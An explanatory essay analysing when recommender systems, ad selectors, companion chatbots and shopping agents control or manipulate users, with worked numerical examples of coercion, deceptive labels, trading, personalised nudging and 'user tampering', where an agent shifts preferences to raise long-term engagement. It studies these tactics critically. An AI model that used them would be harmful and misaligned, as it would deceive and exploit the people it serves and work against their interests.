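# When Software Agents Control or Manipulate Their Users: The Proposed Criteria

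## What are intelligent software agents, and how do they interact with their users?

An intelligent software agent is a program that uses a model of its environment to pursue a goal and updates that model from what it observes. Recommender systems, advertising systems and some chatbots fit this description. Their environment consists largely of their users, so their success depends on what those users do. The software's owners therefore have an interest in steering users, and philosophers and computer scientists have tried to determine when such steering amounts to control or manipulation.

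When a viewer finishes a film about baking bread on a video site, the site has to suggest what to watch next. YouTube bases these suggestions mainly on the video on the screen, while its homepage relies mostly on the viewer's watch history, according to its help page *How YouTube recommendations work*. The system also compares her habits with other people's. In the blog post *On YouTube's recommendation system*, the company describes a tennis fan who has never watched a jazz video but gets some suggested because other people who like the same tennis videos also like jazz. This method is called collaborative filtering, and it works without any information about what tennis or jazz is. Whether the viewer picks a suggested video or closes the tab, the system records her response and uses it for the next list.

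### The definition and the cycle

*An Analysis of the Interaction Between Intelligent Software Agents and Human Users* (Burr, Cristianini and Ladyman, 2018) adapts its definition of an intelligent software agent from a standard artificial intelligence textbook. The definition covers any program that can be described as having a model of its environment, using that model to take actions that serve its goals, and acquiring information to update the model's parameters. An ordinary thermostat has a goal and a sensor, but it doesn't qualify because it never updates a model. Since a program only has to be describable in these terms, it can qualify whether or not it has intentions.

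Burr and his co-authors focus on agents whose goals depend on whether a human user takes a particular action, such as clicking, buying, making a move in a game or going for a run. The interaction is a cycle. The agent first chooses an action, which for a video site means choosing which videos to show and perhaps also their order, layout and timing. The user's response reveals something about what she knows and prefers, and it also determines how well the agent's choice served its goal. The agent then updates its model of the user and chooses again.

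It matters that a user's click both informs the agent and rewards it. Unlike a waiter who just asks a diner what she likes, a waiter on commission learns from her order and also gets paid for it. Over many evenings, he may become very good at predicting what she will order without ever finding out what she would have enjoyed most.

### Choosing by expected utility

Burr and colleagues describe the agent's choice with a formula from decision theory:

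EU(a, s) = Σ P(s′ | a, s) × U(a, s′), summed over all possible outcomes s′

Here *a* is an action the agent could take, such as showing a certain video, and *s* is the present state of the environment, including whatever the agent has recorded about the viewer. Each *s′* is a state that might follow, such as the viewer watching to the end, leaving after a minute or ignoring the suggestion. P(s′ | a, s) is the probability of that outcome given the action and the present state. U(a, s′) is the utility, a number for how good the outcome is by the agent's standard. It depends on the action as well as the outcome because two videos that hold a viewer equally long may bring in different amounts of advertising money. The expected utility of the action, EU, is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. The agent calculates EU for every available action and takes the action with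 the highest value.

To illustrate the formula with invented numbers, suppose the baker has a 30 per cent chance of watching all of a ten-minute tutorial, a 10 per cent chance of leaving after one minute, and a 60 per cent chance of ignoring it. If utility is minutes watched, the tutorial's expected utility is 0.3 × 10 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.6 × 0, or 3.1. The alternatives are a short clip of kitchen disasters, which many people click on but soon leave, and a long compilation, which few people click on but those who do watch to the end.

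| Candidate | Chance of a click | Expected minutes watched |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-minute tutorial | 0.40 | 3.1 |
| Four-minute clip of kitchen disasters | 0.60 | 0.9 |
| Forty-minute compilation | 0.25 | 10.0 |

An agent that scores its options by clicks shows the baker the clip, while one that scores them by minutes watched shows her the compilation. Both have the same model of her, but neither shows her the tutorial, which may well be what she came for.

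This is why it matters that P, the agent's beliefs, is separate from U, its goals. Burr and colleagues note that the designer selects the utility function and keeps it fixed, while the beliefs can be learned. More data about the baker will improve the program's probabilities, but a program that counts minutes will not start counting good bread. "Utility" here means whatever number the designer has decided to increase, and it carries no moral weight.

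Working systems sometimes look like this. The social network X ranks posts with a model that predicts how likely a user is to engage with each one and combines the predictions into a weighted score, according to xAI's *X algorithm*, the description that accompanies the ranking code. The score is the sum, over possible user actions, of each action's weight times its probability, according to a copy of the documentation hosted by Mintlify. Sharing a post or following its author has a positive weight, while blocking, muting and reporting have negative weights. A user can take more than one of these actions, such as sharing a post and following its author, but the score still equals an expected utility if the utility of a combination is just the sum of its weights.

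The weights reflect someone's decision about what counts as a good outcome. *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, from CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, reports one reading of the code Twitter released in 2023. In that reading, a reply counted as much as 27 retweets, a reply that the original author answered counted as much as 75, and a like counted as half a retweet. CSMaP took these figures from an explanatory file and warned that the released code lacked key parameters, so they may not match what ran in practice.

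For most systems, outsiders get even less information than this. *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems* (2026), a study of YouTube's recommendations, tested whether the site favours videos close in meaning to the one the user watches next, and found that its ranking did no better than chance on that measure. The study concludes that closeness in meaning is at most one of many factors, and the ranker's actual objectives can't be observed from outside.

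### Bounded rationality, on both sides

No real agent carries out the full calculation. It may lack information about the present state, memory, time to compute, or a complete list of its options. The economist Herbert Simon developed the idea of bounded rationality in the 1950s to describe decision-makers under such limits. They rely on heuristics, shortcuts that approximate good decisions in the settings where they usually apply but can go badly wrong elsewhere.

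The viewer can't inspect billions of videos, so she looks at the first few and judges them by title and thumbnail. This usually works because most thumbnails resemble their videos. A recommender helps her when it filters out videos she clearly wouldn't want. But anyone who can predict her shortcuts can also arrange the list to exploit them.

Software agents can use methods such as Q-learning to estimate an action's expected reward directly from experience, without enumerating the possible outcomes. Bandit algorithms divide their choices between options that have produced high rewards so far and options they have tried too few times to evaluate. Companies also run A/B tests, which show different versions of a page to different groups of users and compare the results. Google used one to choose among 41 shades of blue for its links.

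All these methods can find something that works without anyone knowing why it works. Burr and colleagues point out that a design process may find a highly effective heuristic by chance and then exploit it. The tendency has since gone further. When X released its ranking code in January 2026, its documentation described the removal of every hand-engineered feature and most hand-written heuristics, as PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* reported. The model instead works from users' histories of likes, replies and shares. An engineer can read the weights on these actions, but can no longer consult a written rule to see why one post seems more likely than another to get a reply.

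### Clicks, minutes and stars

Some agents ask their users what they want through ratings and surveys, which are called explicit feedback. An agent can also observe a user's behaviour and treat it as a sign of what she likes, which is called implicit feedback. This takes fewer resources and bothers the user less. The most familiar measure is click-through rate, the number of clicks on an item divided by the number of times it appeared. Google's help page *Click-through rate (CTR)* gives the example of an advertisement shown 100 times and clicked 5 times, for a rate of 5 per cent, and calls a high rate a good indication that users find the item helpful and relevant.

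YouTube's history suggests some caution about treating a click as approval. The company says it learned in 2011 that people click on videos they don't go on to watch. Its example is a tennis fan who looks for Wimbledon highlights but keeps landing on videos of people in their bedrooms talking about the match. In 2012 YouTube added watch time to its signals, and views immediately fell by 20 per cent.

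Developers can build watch time into a recommendation model by changing how much each click counts in training. *Counteracting Duration Bias in Video Recommendation via Counterfactual Watch Time* (2024) describes an earlier YouTube model that did this with weighted logistic regression, a statistical method for predicting yes-or-no events. Each click counted in proportion to the time the viewer spent watching, so a click followed by ten minutes of viewing counted more than one followed by ten seconds. But watch time can overstate interest in long videos. Someone who abandons a forty-minute video halfway adds twenty minutes of watch time, while someone who loves a three-minute video and finishes it adds only three. Implicit feedback always reflects influences besides the user's interest, such as a video's length, its position on the page and its existing popularity.

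YouTube then ran into the harder problem that people regret some of what they watch. A man who spent more than a decade building the system admits in the blog post that he has stayed up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language. So the company began asking viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and it counts only time spent on videos with four or five stars as "valued watchtime". Few people fill in surveys, so another model predicts how everyone else would have answered, and the company holds back some real answers to check the predictions. In 2025 Search Engine Journal reported that clicks and watch time remained important alongside likes, dislikes and survey responses.

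Each of these fixes brought the measure closer to what the viewer might endorse on reflection, but all of them are still proxies. For most viewers, even the survey answers are guessed from their behaviour.

### When the two goals part

An agent and its user cooperate to the extent that their utility functions match and compete to the extent that they don't, even if the user never notices. A search engine is mostly cooperative, since it succeeds when the user finds her link and leaves. A site funded by advertising usually benefits more if she stays. Burr and colleagues complain that the technical literature often treats "maximise relevance for the user" and "maximise click-through rate" as the same goal, although they aren't necessarily the same.

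An agent's goals and its users' interests often coincide. A news site that wants traffic has good reason to offer articles its readers value. YouTube says that when it demoted salacious and tabloid-type videos, total watch time rose by 0.5 per cent over two and a half months. The increase is small and the figure is the company's own, but it counts against the idea that promoting junk always increases engagement.

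A 2012 experiment by Hensinger, Flaounas and Cristianini suggests otherwise. They collected the most-clicked stories from six news outlets, including the BBC, and paired them with less popular stories from the same section on the same day. A program learned from the headlines and short descriptions to score how appealing a story looked. When 33 outlets were scored using what the program had learned from the BBC's audience, the Daily Mirror, the Daily Mail and the Sun ranked above the BBC, even though these readers had gone to the BBC. Burr and colleagues suggest that such systems may be learning what people can't resist rather than what they want. The experiment doesn't prove this, because it measured an audience's average taste rather than any one reader's, and a person can sincerely want a serious newspaper with an occasional silly story. But an agent that receives only clicks can't distinguish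 that person from someone who clicks on stories they can't resist but don't want.

### From news feeds to companions

In 2018 the standard examples were news and video recommenders, online advertising, video games that adapt to the player, and fitness trackers. An agent can meet the definition without working against its user. For example, a fitness tracker may be designed to succeed when its wearer exercises, which may be exactly her goal.

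Chatbots with memory are a newer case. Remembering a user's details gives a program something to update, but to count as an intelligent software agent it also needs a goal that depends on what the user does. ChatGPT's advertising system clearly has one. In February 2026 OpenAI began testing ads matched to the current conversation, past chats and past interactions with ads, according to its *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). If memory and ad personalisation are on, the system may also use saved memories. It chooses among eligible ads by a relevance-weighted second-price auction, in which relevance counts along with the bid and the runner-up's offer helps set the price. OpenAI's guide for advertisers, *Ads in ChatGPT*, says the system aims to maximise value for both advertiser and user, but doesn't say how it trades one against the other. OpenAI also says that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers.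 If that is right, the goal that depends on the user's clicks belongs to the ad selector and not to the part of ChatGPT that writes the answers.

Companion apps, which offer conversation as a kind of relationship, can fit the definition more directly, because the conversation itself is the means of reaching the goal. *Before Bringing It Up* (2026) describes how the social chatbot XiaoIce combined emotional understanding with a model of the user in a design optimised for sustained engagement. Memory in these apps can be elaborate. On the app Nika AI, companions write a journal entry about the interaction and their supposed feelings once a conversation passes fifty exchanges, according to *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026). *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers and companion chatbots, advises designers not to use responsiveness to maximise engagement.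 This advice doesn't show that every companion app does so, and an app that charges a flat fee may have less reason to than one that sells advertising.

Shopping agents change this cycle. According to the law firm Ashurst, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority uses the example of a personal shopping and finance agent that monitors prices, negotiates offers and switches providers. Bristows, another law firm, asks in *AI agents are starting to act for consumers* what happens if such a system puts commercial incentives ahead of the consumer's interests. A shopping agent with permission to buy can act without the click that a recommender needs from the user. The user is left to set the task, approve or complain about the result, and decide whether to keep the service. She may never see the offers the agent passed over, in which case her satisfaction is weak evidence that it chose well.

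## When does such an agent control its user, and by what means?

Burr and colleagues call the software the controlling agent and the user the controlled agent. They don't explicitly define control, but their model implies three conditions for it. First, the agent's reward depends on what the user does. Second, the agent's actions change the probability of what the user does, so that for some behaviour b, such as clicking, P(b | a) differs from P(b | a′), where a and a′ are two actions open to the agent. Third, the agent receives feedback, so it can correct itself when a choice fails. Control in this sense means steering someone's behaviour towards states that serve the controller's goal, with some probability of success.

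The site that suggests videos to the baker meets these conditions. It earns more when she watches longer, some lists keep her watching longer than others, and her response affects the next list. A roadside billboard for flour doesn't meet them. Its owner profits when drivers buy flour, and it may well make them more likely to buy, but it doesn't change in response to whether they do. A feed that shows posts strictly in order of arrival doesn't adjust to its users' responses either. Klenk (2020), in *Digital Well-Being and Manipulation Online*, uses the same model for an argument about manipulation, but he accepts it only on the condition that it describes the software correctly.

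The conditions are easy to meet, perhaps too easy. Few people would say that a busker controls passers-by, but he meets the conditions because he earns more when people stop, his choice of song affects how many do, and he drops the songs that drive them away.

The criteria can also hold in reverse, with the user controlling the agent. The baker wants good videos, her clicks change what the site shows her, and she can see whether the next list is any better. In cybernetics, the study of feedback and control, *Inside every white box there are two black boxes* (Glanville, 1982) argued that which part of a feedback loop counts as the controller depends on one's point of view. A thermostat switches the heating on and off, but the room's temperature, which the heating helps to produce, also switches the thermostat.

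According to Principia Cybernetica Web, an online reference work on cybernetics, a controller can change the controlled system in any way, including destroying it, while the controlled system can affect the controller only by changing the controller's picture of it. That asymmetry is hard to find between a website and its user. The baker does affect the site only through its record of her, as a controlled system would, but the site's influence is also limited, because it can affect her only through what she sees and hears.

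The site and its user differ mainly in their resources. The site determines nearly everything on the screen and has data on the choices of millions of people, while the user has only her own visits to go on. The Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), which applies research on behaviour to public policy, says in *The behavioural science of online harm and manipulation* (2019) that deliberate design, behavioural data and mass experimentation can leave consumers open to harm and manipulation. This gives some reason to call the site the controller, but the difference between it and the user is one of degree.

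### Dennett's stricter condition

The philosopher Daniel Dennett set a stricter condition in *Elbow Room* (1984). A controller must be able to drive the thing it controls into whichever of that thing's normal states the controller wants. Someone flying a model plane by radio meets this condition, because they can make it climb, turn or land at will. A gust of wind can throw the plane about but doesn't control it. The busker doesn't meet the condition either, because he can't make a given passer-by stop.

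Dennett's later lecture, *Autonomy, Consciousness, and Freedom* (2019), separates control from causation by comparing remote control with ballistic trajectories. A person who throws a ball causes its flight but can't correct it after letting go. A drone pilot on the ground can correct the drone's flight, because feedback loops bring the pilot current information about the effect of each push on the joystick. Under both the strict and the loose account, causing something without feedback does not count as controlling it.

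A recommender falls between the thrown ball and the drone. Once a list is on the baker's screen, the system usually cannot use her response to adjust that list, only to choose the next one. So if the system controls anything, it controls a series of choices, such as an evening's viewing, more than any single click.

A user also differs from a drone flown from the ground in that she controls her own behavior. Dennett and the philosopher Keith Frankish have worked on a thought experiment in which they move a drone's controls from the ground into the aircraft, step by step, until the drone is the only agent that controls it. A person who opens a video site already controls herself in this way, so anything the site does to her has to work through her own control of her behavior.

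Control is still possible. In *Open-Ended Control vs. Closed-Ended Control*, a paper about explanation in biology, Winning discusses the idea that a control signal determines the form of an effect while supplying little of the energy for it. A phone notification fits that description well, since the user does all the walking, tapping and paying. Winning also requires a systematic relation between what the controller detects and what it brings about, so a notification sent at random times wouldn't qualify, even if it sometimes worked.

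### Is a raised probability control, or only influence?

Taken literally, Dennett's condition excludes some ordinary cases of control. A driver on an icy road has partial control of the car, and a sheepdog controls a flock even if a sheep occasionally gets away. Winning quotes an engineering definition of a control system as one that can achieve a desired response "in the face of external disturbances", which systems can do more or less well.

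*The contours of control*, a paper on the philosophy of action, measures how much control a person has over her own actions by her success rate at carrying out an intention across a large and well-chosen set of possible circumstances. For software, the measure could be adapted to how often the site would get the baker to watch, including on evenings when she is busy, tired or halfway through a novel. A site that succeeds only when she has nothing better to do doesn't have much control over her.

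But a success rate can overstate how much control an agent has. If the baker was going to watch the tutorial anyway, the site's suggestion counts as a success even though it changed nothing. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) excludes such cases by defining control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals that aren't a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably.

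Control requires both influence, measured by how far the agent moves the probability of a result from what it would otherwise have been, and reliability in getting the result it seeks. It therefore seems best to treat the two separately.

Suppose that 10 people in 1,000 click on a plain advertisement and 14 in 1,000 click on a version fitted to their personality. The fitted version has raised the probability of a click by 40 per cent, but 986 people in 1,000 still ignore it. Burr and colleagues take an increase of up to 40 per cent in one advertising experiment as clear evidence that software can significantly control a user's behaviour. If the starting rate in that experiment was close to 10 in 1,000, "influence" would be a more accurate word than "control".

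If a million people see the advertisement and decide independently, the plain version gets about 10,000 clicks and the fitted one about 14,000, with chance variation of only about 120 either way. The company can bring the total to almost any figure in between by choosing how many people see each version. Within that range, Dennett's condition comes close to holding for the crowd, though it fails for every person in it. People who disagree about whether recommenders control their users may well be thinking of different things, some of the crowd and others of the individual.

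Influencing what someone wants is also different from deciding it. *Group agents, moral competence and duty-bearers* describes a person as having "negative control" over her goals when nobody else has the capacity to interfere with them arbitrarily, where interfering means being decisive about what those goals are. If someone has that capacity, she lacks negative control even if they never use it. A recommender is rarely decisive about what the baker wants, at least within one evening, but it can be decisive about whether a certain video ever reaches her.

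Chin and colleagues distinguish the entity that sets goals from the system it uses to achieve them. On their account, the company would be the controller, since it sets the recommender's goal, and the recommender would be its instrument. They also require that the instrument have enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in its way, which cybernetics calls requisite variety. A site with billions of videos can keep responding to the baker's moods long after a site with ten would have run out of options.

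The same paper argues that people can lose control without any AI gaining it. If an app's badly timed alerts spoil a user's evening of reading, she has less control over her evening, even if she never opens the app. So if a user complains that she has lost control of her time, it doesn't follow that an agent has gained that control.

### Four means and one invented example

Like the agent, the user picks the option that seems best to her. Burr and colleagues sort the means of control by the part of this decision each one acts on:

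- Coercion restricts her options, by denying access to some of them or attaching conditions.
- Deception falsifies her assessment of what an option is worth.
- Trading gives her an option that the agent expects to benefit both of them.
- Nudging works on her biases and shortcuts, without removing options or materially changing their costs.

They classify trading and nudging as persuasion, which they define as any influence that involves neither coercion nor deception. Coercion, deception, trading and nudging all act on a user whose beliefs and wants stay the same. Lasting changes to beliefs and wants belong to a separate category called second-order effects.

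The following example is invented. A user opens a site that offers an article, X, and a video, Y. The numbers are utilities.

| Choice | Worth to the user | Worth to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Article X | 5 | 1 |
| Video Y | 2 | 4 |
| Leaving | 3 | 0 |

Left alone, the user takes X, which gives her 5 and the agent 1. The agent would get 4 if she took Y, but she would rather leave than take Y.

**Coercion.** The agent makes her watch an advert before she can read anything. The advert earns the agent 1, but the time and irritation reduce X's value to her by 1. X is now worth 4 to her, which is still better than leaving, so she stays and the agent earns 2. Sites that demand personal data before they open work the same way.

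**Deception.** The agent gives Y a false label that makes it look worth 6. The user picks Y and gets 2, while the agent earns 4. Her reasoning is valid, but it starts from a false belief about Y's value. Clickbait and pop-ups that warn of a nonexistent virus work this way. Some clickbait sends people through several links before they discover that the promised content doesn't exist, and each of those links may count as another success for the agent.

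**Trading.** The agent finds an item worth 6 to the user and 2 to itself. She takes it, and both are better off by 1 than with X. The agent needs some idea of what she values. She may have stated it, as when a hotel site asks whether location or price matters more to her. The agent may have inferred it from her behaviour, or a designer may have assumed it, as with a price comparison site designed as if everyone prefers the cheapest offer. The agent models her utility, but her gain is only a means to its own reward.

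Mutual gain doesn't determine how the two sides divide the benefit. The new item is worth 1 more to the user than X. An agent that knows this can charge her 0.9 for it, and she will still accept because she comes out 0.1 ahead. Burr and his co-authors note that large-scale data collection may let an agent adjust prices in this way, sometimes for a particular user and in real time.

In the nudging case, the agent sets Y to play automatically. The user can stop it with one click and read X instead, but out of inertia she stays with Y 60 per cent of the time. The agent's expected reward is 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 1 = 2.8, and the user's is 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 5 = 3.2.

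| Means | What the user ends up with | User's utility | Agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | X | 5 | 1 |
| Coercion | X after the advert | 4 | 2 |
| Deception | Y | 2 | 4 |
| Trading | The better item | 6 | 2 |
| Nudging | Y 60% of the time, otherwise X | 3.2 | 2.8 |

An agent that considers only its own reward and looks only one round ahead will choose the false label. If its designers forbid lying, it will choose autoplay. The trade is the best outcome for the user, but it gives the agent no more reward than the forced advert does.

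Suppose the agent tried to get her to take Y honestly, by paying her. It would have to offer a little over 3, the difference to her between X and Y, and would keep a little under 1 of the 4 it earns. That is less than it gets from X without doing anything. So in this example, getting her to take Y is profitable only because the agent can use autoplay instead of paying her.

### What the power to leave changes

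The user can close the page at any time, which is worth 3 to her in the example. This limits what the agent can take from her. A forced advert must lower her payoff by less than 2, or X will no longer be better for her than leaving. If autoplay works with probability p, she averages 5 − 3p per visit and the agent averages 1 + 3p. Once p passes two thirds, her average falls below 3, and a user who knows what her visits are worth will give up the site.

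The limit keeps her from ending up worse off than she would be without the site, but the agent can still take almost all of the benefit the site gave her, which is the difference between 5 and 3.

Being able to leave also doesn't help her if a false label misleads her, because she finds out too late and ends up with 2, less than the 3 she would have had by leaving. Leaving may also be worth less than 3. If all her friends use the service and she would miss them, it might be worth only 1, and then the compulsory advert can reduce her payoff by up to 4 before she leaves.

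Whether this power defeats the claim of control depends on what the agent is supposed to control. A drone that could fly off for good at any moment would be a poor example of something under control, but an employee who is free to resign still follows instructions at work. Chin and colleagues suggest that someone can lose control at a lower level while keeping it at a higher one. The baker may have little say over which video starts next, even though she is completely free to decide whether to keep her account.

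The agent in this example can get the user to read X by leaving her alone, to watch Y by lying to her, and to leave by making the advert cost more than 2. It can therefore put her into any of the three states, so it controls her even by Dennett's strict standard. This is possible because, in the example, the agent knows her values exactly and she always believes the label. Real agents have much worse information and real users become suspicious, so Dennett's condition is harder to meet in practice than the example suggests.

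### Nudges that adapt to the person

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised the term "nudge", use "choice architecture" for the way someone arranges and presents a set of options. Burr and colleagues report that the best-known nudges include defaults, reminders, simpler forms and comparisons with what one's neighbours do. Some online nudges simply copy these. For example, a pre-ticked box works much the same on a screen as on paper.

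Burr and his co-authors argue that an agent can't avoid nudging its users, because every list has some order and the order has some effect. That inference seems hasty. A site has to put some item first, but it doesn't have to choose that item for its effect on the user. A shuffled list also influences her choice, but it doesn't steer her, because nothing connects that influence to the agent's goal.

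An agent that learns from its users can find out which nudges work on each of them. The legal scholar Karen Yeung coined the word "hypernudge" in 2017 for this kind of data-driven nudging.

A site can earn more by adapting its methods to each user. Suppose that two users, Ana and Ben, both have the values in the example. Autoplay gets Ana to take Y 60 per cent of the time but works on Ben only 10 per cent of the time. A badge that reads "popular with your friends" works on Ben 50 per cent of the time and on Ana 10 per cent. If the site uses autoplay on everyone, it earns 2.8 from Ana and 1.3 from Ben, an average of 2.05. If it uses autoplay on Ana and the badge on Ben, the average rises to 2.65. Ana is no worse off than before, but Ben's average drops from 4.7 to 3.5 because the site has replaced a method he usually resists with one that works on him more often.

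The site can do this with a bandit algorithm and doesn't need a model of Ben's personality. Some other systems do infer personality traits from online behaviour and tailor messages to match. According to Burr and colleagues, most companies in 2018 still relied on cruder nudges, such as Amazon's favouring the Kindle edition of a book over the paperback.

Adaptation can also make a user's ability to leave less of a protection. Some game developers monitor players' attention and adjust the game just before a player loses interest and quits, probably so that more players reach the parts that cost money. In the example, a system that responded to signs of leaving in this way would increase autoplay towards the two-thirds mark and stop just short of it.

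The same methods can also serve the user. A fitness tracker can learn when its wearer is likely to act on a reminder, and remind her at such a time that the bedtime she chose is near. In the terms of the example, this nudge moves her from Y to X. She has two goals that conflict at eleven at night, and the reminder supports the one she committed to in advance. But if the tracker's maker profits when users stay up late on their phones, it may drop the reminders.

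### Agents between two users

A ride-sharing app interacts with both a driver and a passenger, who rate each other, and it uses the ratings to match people. Burr and colleagues see this as a form of trading between the two users, with the software as the intermediary. The driver keeps the car clean because a good rating is valuable, so nobody from the company has to inspect it.

Passenger ratings are also an efficient way to steer drivers. They supply the feedback that the third condition for control requires, so passengers do part of the controlling for the app, unpaid and probably without seeing it as control.

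The interests of the two sides conflict over money. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a passenger would pay up to 20 for a ride and a driver would accept anything from 12 upwards. The app charges 18, pays the driver 13 and keeps 5. The passenger gains 2 and the driver gains 1, so everyone is better off than with no ride, and this counts as trading. But the app could also have charged 15 and paid 14, which would have left both users better off still. The app can choose among many prices that benefit everyone, and neither user sees the other's limit.

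For the same reason, a designer can't solve the problem by programming the software to adopt the user's goals. The app has two users, and any change in the fare that helps one hurts the other, unless the app takes a smaller share.

### Where the categories are in dispute

Burr and colleagues list offering incentives among the ways an artificial agent can control a user. By that criterion, a site that finds the baker exactly the tutorial she was hoping for has controlled her. This is acceptable in the neutral vocabulary of control theory, since the site did steer her towards something that serves its goal. But it sounds wrong in ordinary speech, perhaps because she got what she wanted.

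Suppose the user's tastes change. If the better item becomes worth 4 to her instead of 6, she goes back to X, and the trading agent has to look for something else she likes. If Y becomes worth 0 instead of 2, autoplay may still lead her to Y 60 per cent of the time, because it never relied on her liking Y. Her average then falls to 2. The false label also still works. An agent that trades has to follow the user's wants to succeed, so she steers it about as much as it steers her. An agent that nudges or deceives can succeed against her wants, at least until she dislikes Y enough to press the button. Because the engineering definition emphasizes disturbances, it counts nudging and deception as greater control than trading.

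Klenk reads the taxonomy as treating nudging as more manipulative than trading. He agrees, because a trader, unlike a nudger, has to represent the other person's reasons for acting.

Trading and nudging aren't the only forms of persuasion. A sleep app that truthfully explains what a late night does to reaction times persuades its user without offering a deal or exploiting a bias. Burr and his co-authors present trading and nudging only as two important cases, so their taxonomy allows for plain argument but doesn't list it separately. Their summary of the taxonomy describes persuasion as control through a change of attitudes and beliefs. That description fits an argument rather well but doesn't fit a discount, which they class as trading, because a discount changes what the user pays and can leave her attitudes unchanged.

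Coercion is harder to distinguish from ordinary terms of service. The paper counts an advert that the user can't skip as a mild form of coercion, on the ground that she has no choice. But in the example she could leave with 3, and she stays because 4 is better. She is 1 worse off than if she could read X for free. Compared with having no site to visit, though, she gains 1 and the agent gains 2, which is a trade. Which comparison is right depends on whether she was entitled to read X for free, so the formula can't determine it.

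A German antitrust case against Facebook, current when the paper appeared, raised this question about personal data. Regulators considered whether the company had used its popularity to coerce people into accepting its terms. They debated whether exploiting the fear of social isolation was a form of extortion, or whether anyone was free to reject the terms. As in the example, the dispute was about how much leaving is worth to the user, and whether a company may profit when it is worth little.

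The boundary between coercion and nudging raises a similar problem. By Thaler and Sunstein's definition, a nudge must be easy and cheap to avoid. Closing an autoplaying video takes one click, but cancelling a subscription might take two screens, ten screens, or a phone call during office hours. At some point the company has attached a condition to leaving, which is coercion, but the definition doesn't specify where that point is.

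Nudging and deception are hard to separate because people draw conclusions from how a page presents things as well as what it states. Burr and colleagues hold that emotional associations and social pressure aren't deceptive, since they don't misrepresent the options. But later in the paper they give "a coercive or deceptive nudge" as an example, which their own definitions rule out.

The article *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* instead defines online manipulation as covert influence that targets and exploits weaknesses in a person's decision-making. Such influence needn't involve a false statement about anything on offer. The badge that works on Ben may correctly state that several of his friends watched Y, but he doesn't know that the site shows it to him because he gives in to badges.

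Finally, suppose the autoplaying video appears under the words "Chosen for you". The user has been deceived if she takes this to mean that someone picked Y because it would suit her, since no one did. But if she takes it to mean that a program picked Y after studying her, the label is true and the autoplay is still only a nudge.

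## Can repeated interaction change what a user believes and wants?

People learn from experience. After a month of autoplaying videos, the user in the earlier example may no longer prefer the article to the video, and her beliefs about the world may have changed. Burr and colleagues sort these second-order effects by whether they change her beliefs (P in the expected-utility formula) or her wants (U).

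The baker's beliefs can go wrong even if nobody tells her anything false. Suppose bakers are evenly split on whether home-milled flour makes better bread, but videos in favour get more clicks, so eight of the ten she sees are in favour. If she treats those ten as a fair sample, she'll conclude that four in five bakers favour home-milled flour. Burr and colleagues think people often make this mistake, treating a feed as representative of everything there is when it contains what a program expects them to click on.

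Their main example of a change in wants is behavioural addiction. Someone who refreshes a feed can't predict whether anything new will appear, much as a gambler can't predict when a machine will pay out. Burr and his co-authors borrow the idea of a "failure mode" from the neuroscientist A. David Redish. For example, the brain has opioid receptors so that people can recognise things of value. Heroin stimulates those receptors directly when nothing of value is there. A stream of small, personalised rewards might exploit a comparable weakness, though Burr and his co-authors say there isn't enough evidence to tell.

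### Positive and negative feedback

In a positive feedback loop, a change in one part of a system causes changes elsewhere that amplify the original change, as when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker and the sound rises to a howl. Negative feedback pushes the system back towards where it was. For example, a user who books a holiday no longer needs a hotel, so she stops searching.

Most worries about second-order effects involve positive feedback. A reader's politics influence which articles she clicks on, and her clicks lead the recommender to offer similar articles. If those articles make her more partisan, her next clicks will be more partisan too. This is one route to what Eli Pariser called a filter bubble.

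However, the effect of positive feedback can level off. Suppose that a shift of 1 in her views changes the feed enough to cause a further shift of 0.5, which causes one of 0.25, and so on. Her views settle 2 away from where they started. The loop has no limit of its own only if each shift causes another at least as large. Showing that a loop exists therefore doesn't establish whether its effect is mild or severe. Burr and colleagues describe the evidence from actual news readers as mixed.

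They also consider whether designers could add negative feedback, for example by including opposing opinions in a partisan reader's feed or by limiting how much a heavy user can watch. Some users wouldn't welcome this, such as members of minority groups who value a place to talk without hostile criticism. Companies would probably earn less. A correction may also strengthen the belief it was meant to weaken, although researchers disagree about how often this happens.

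### By-product or plan

In the earlier example, the article X was worth 5 to the user and 1 to the agent, and the video Y was worth 2 to her and 4 to the agent. Suppose each exposure to videos like Y raises her value for Y by 0.5. On some visits, the site shows her only a trailer for Y. She watches it and leaves, so the agent earns 0 instead of the 1 it would have earned from X. She values Y as much as X after six trailers and at 5.5 after seven, so from then on she picks Y whenever the site offers both.

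| Rounds the agent counts | Reward from offering X throughout | Reward from seven trailers, then Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 9 | 9 | 8 |
| 10 | 10 | 12 |
| 20 | 20 | 52 |

An agent that looks only one round ahead never shows the first trailer, but an agent that considers ten or more rounds does better by changing the user.

Her tastes could also change without any such investment. Autoplay earned the agent 2.8 per visit, against 1 for leaving her alone, so even an agent that looks only one round ahead would use it. Since she stays with Y 60 per cent of the time, she will have watched it seven times after about twelve visits. If each viewing adds 0.5 to her liking for Y, she will prefer Y by then, as a by-product that the agent's calculation never included.

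Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, offer a way to tell the two apart. They define "user tampering" as a recommender's influence on people's opinions as part of a policy for maximising long-term engagement. Tampering is "learnable" if the agent can affect a user's preferences and would earn more reward by doing so. The agent "exploits" it if, in at least one situation, it recommends something it would not have recommended after the same training in a world where recommendations had no effect on later preferences. The trailers meet this definition because in such a world they would earn no reward, so the agent wouldn't show them. Autoplay doesn't meet it because the agent would use autoplay in either world.

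The definition doesn't mention intentions, which makes it easier to apply to software. But it also covers a cookery site that starts beginners on easy loaves so that they will come to enjoy baking. Applying the definition requires training the agent a second time in a hypothetical world, which in practice means using simulated users.

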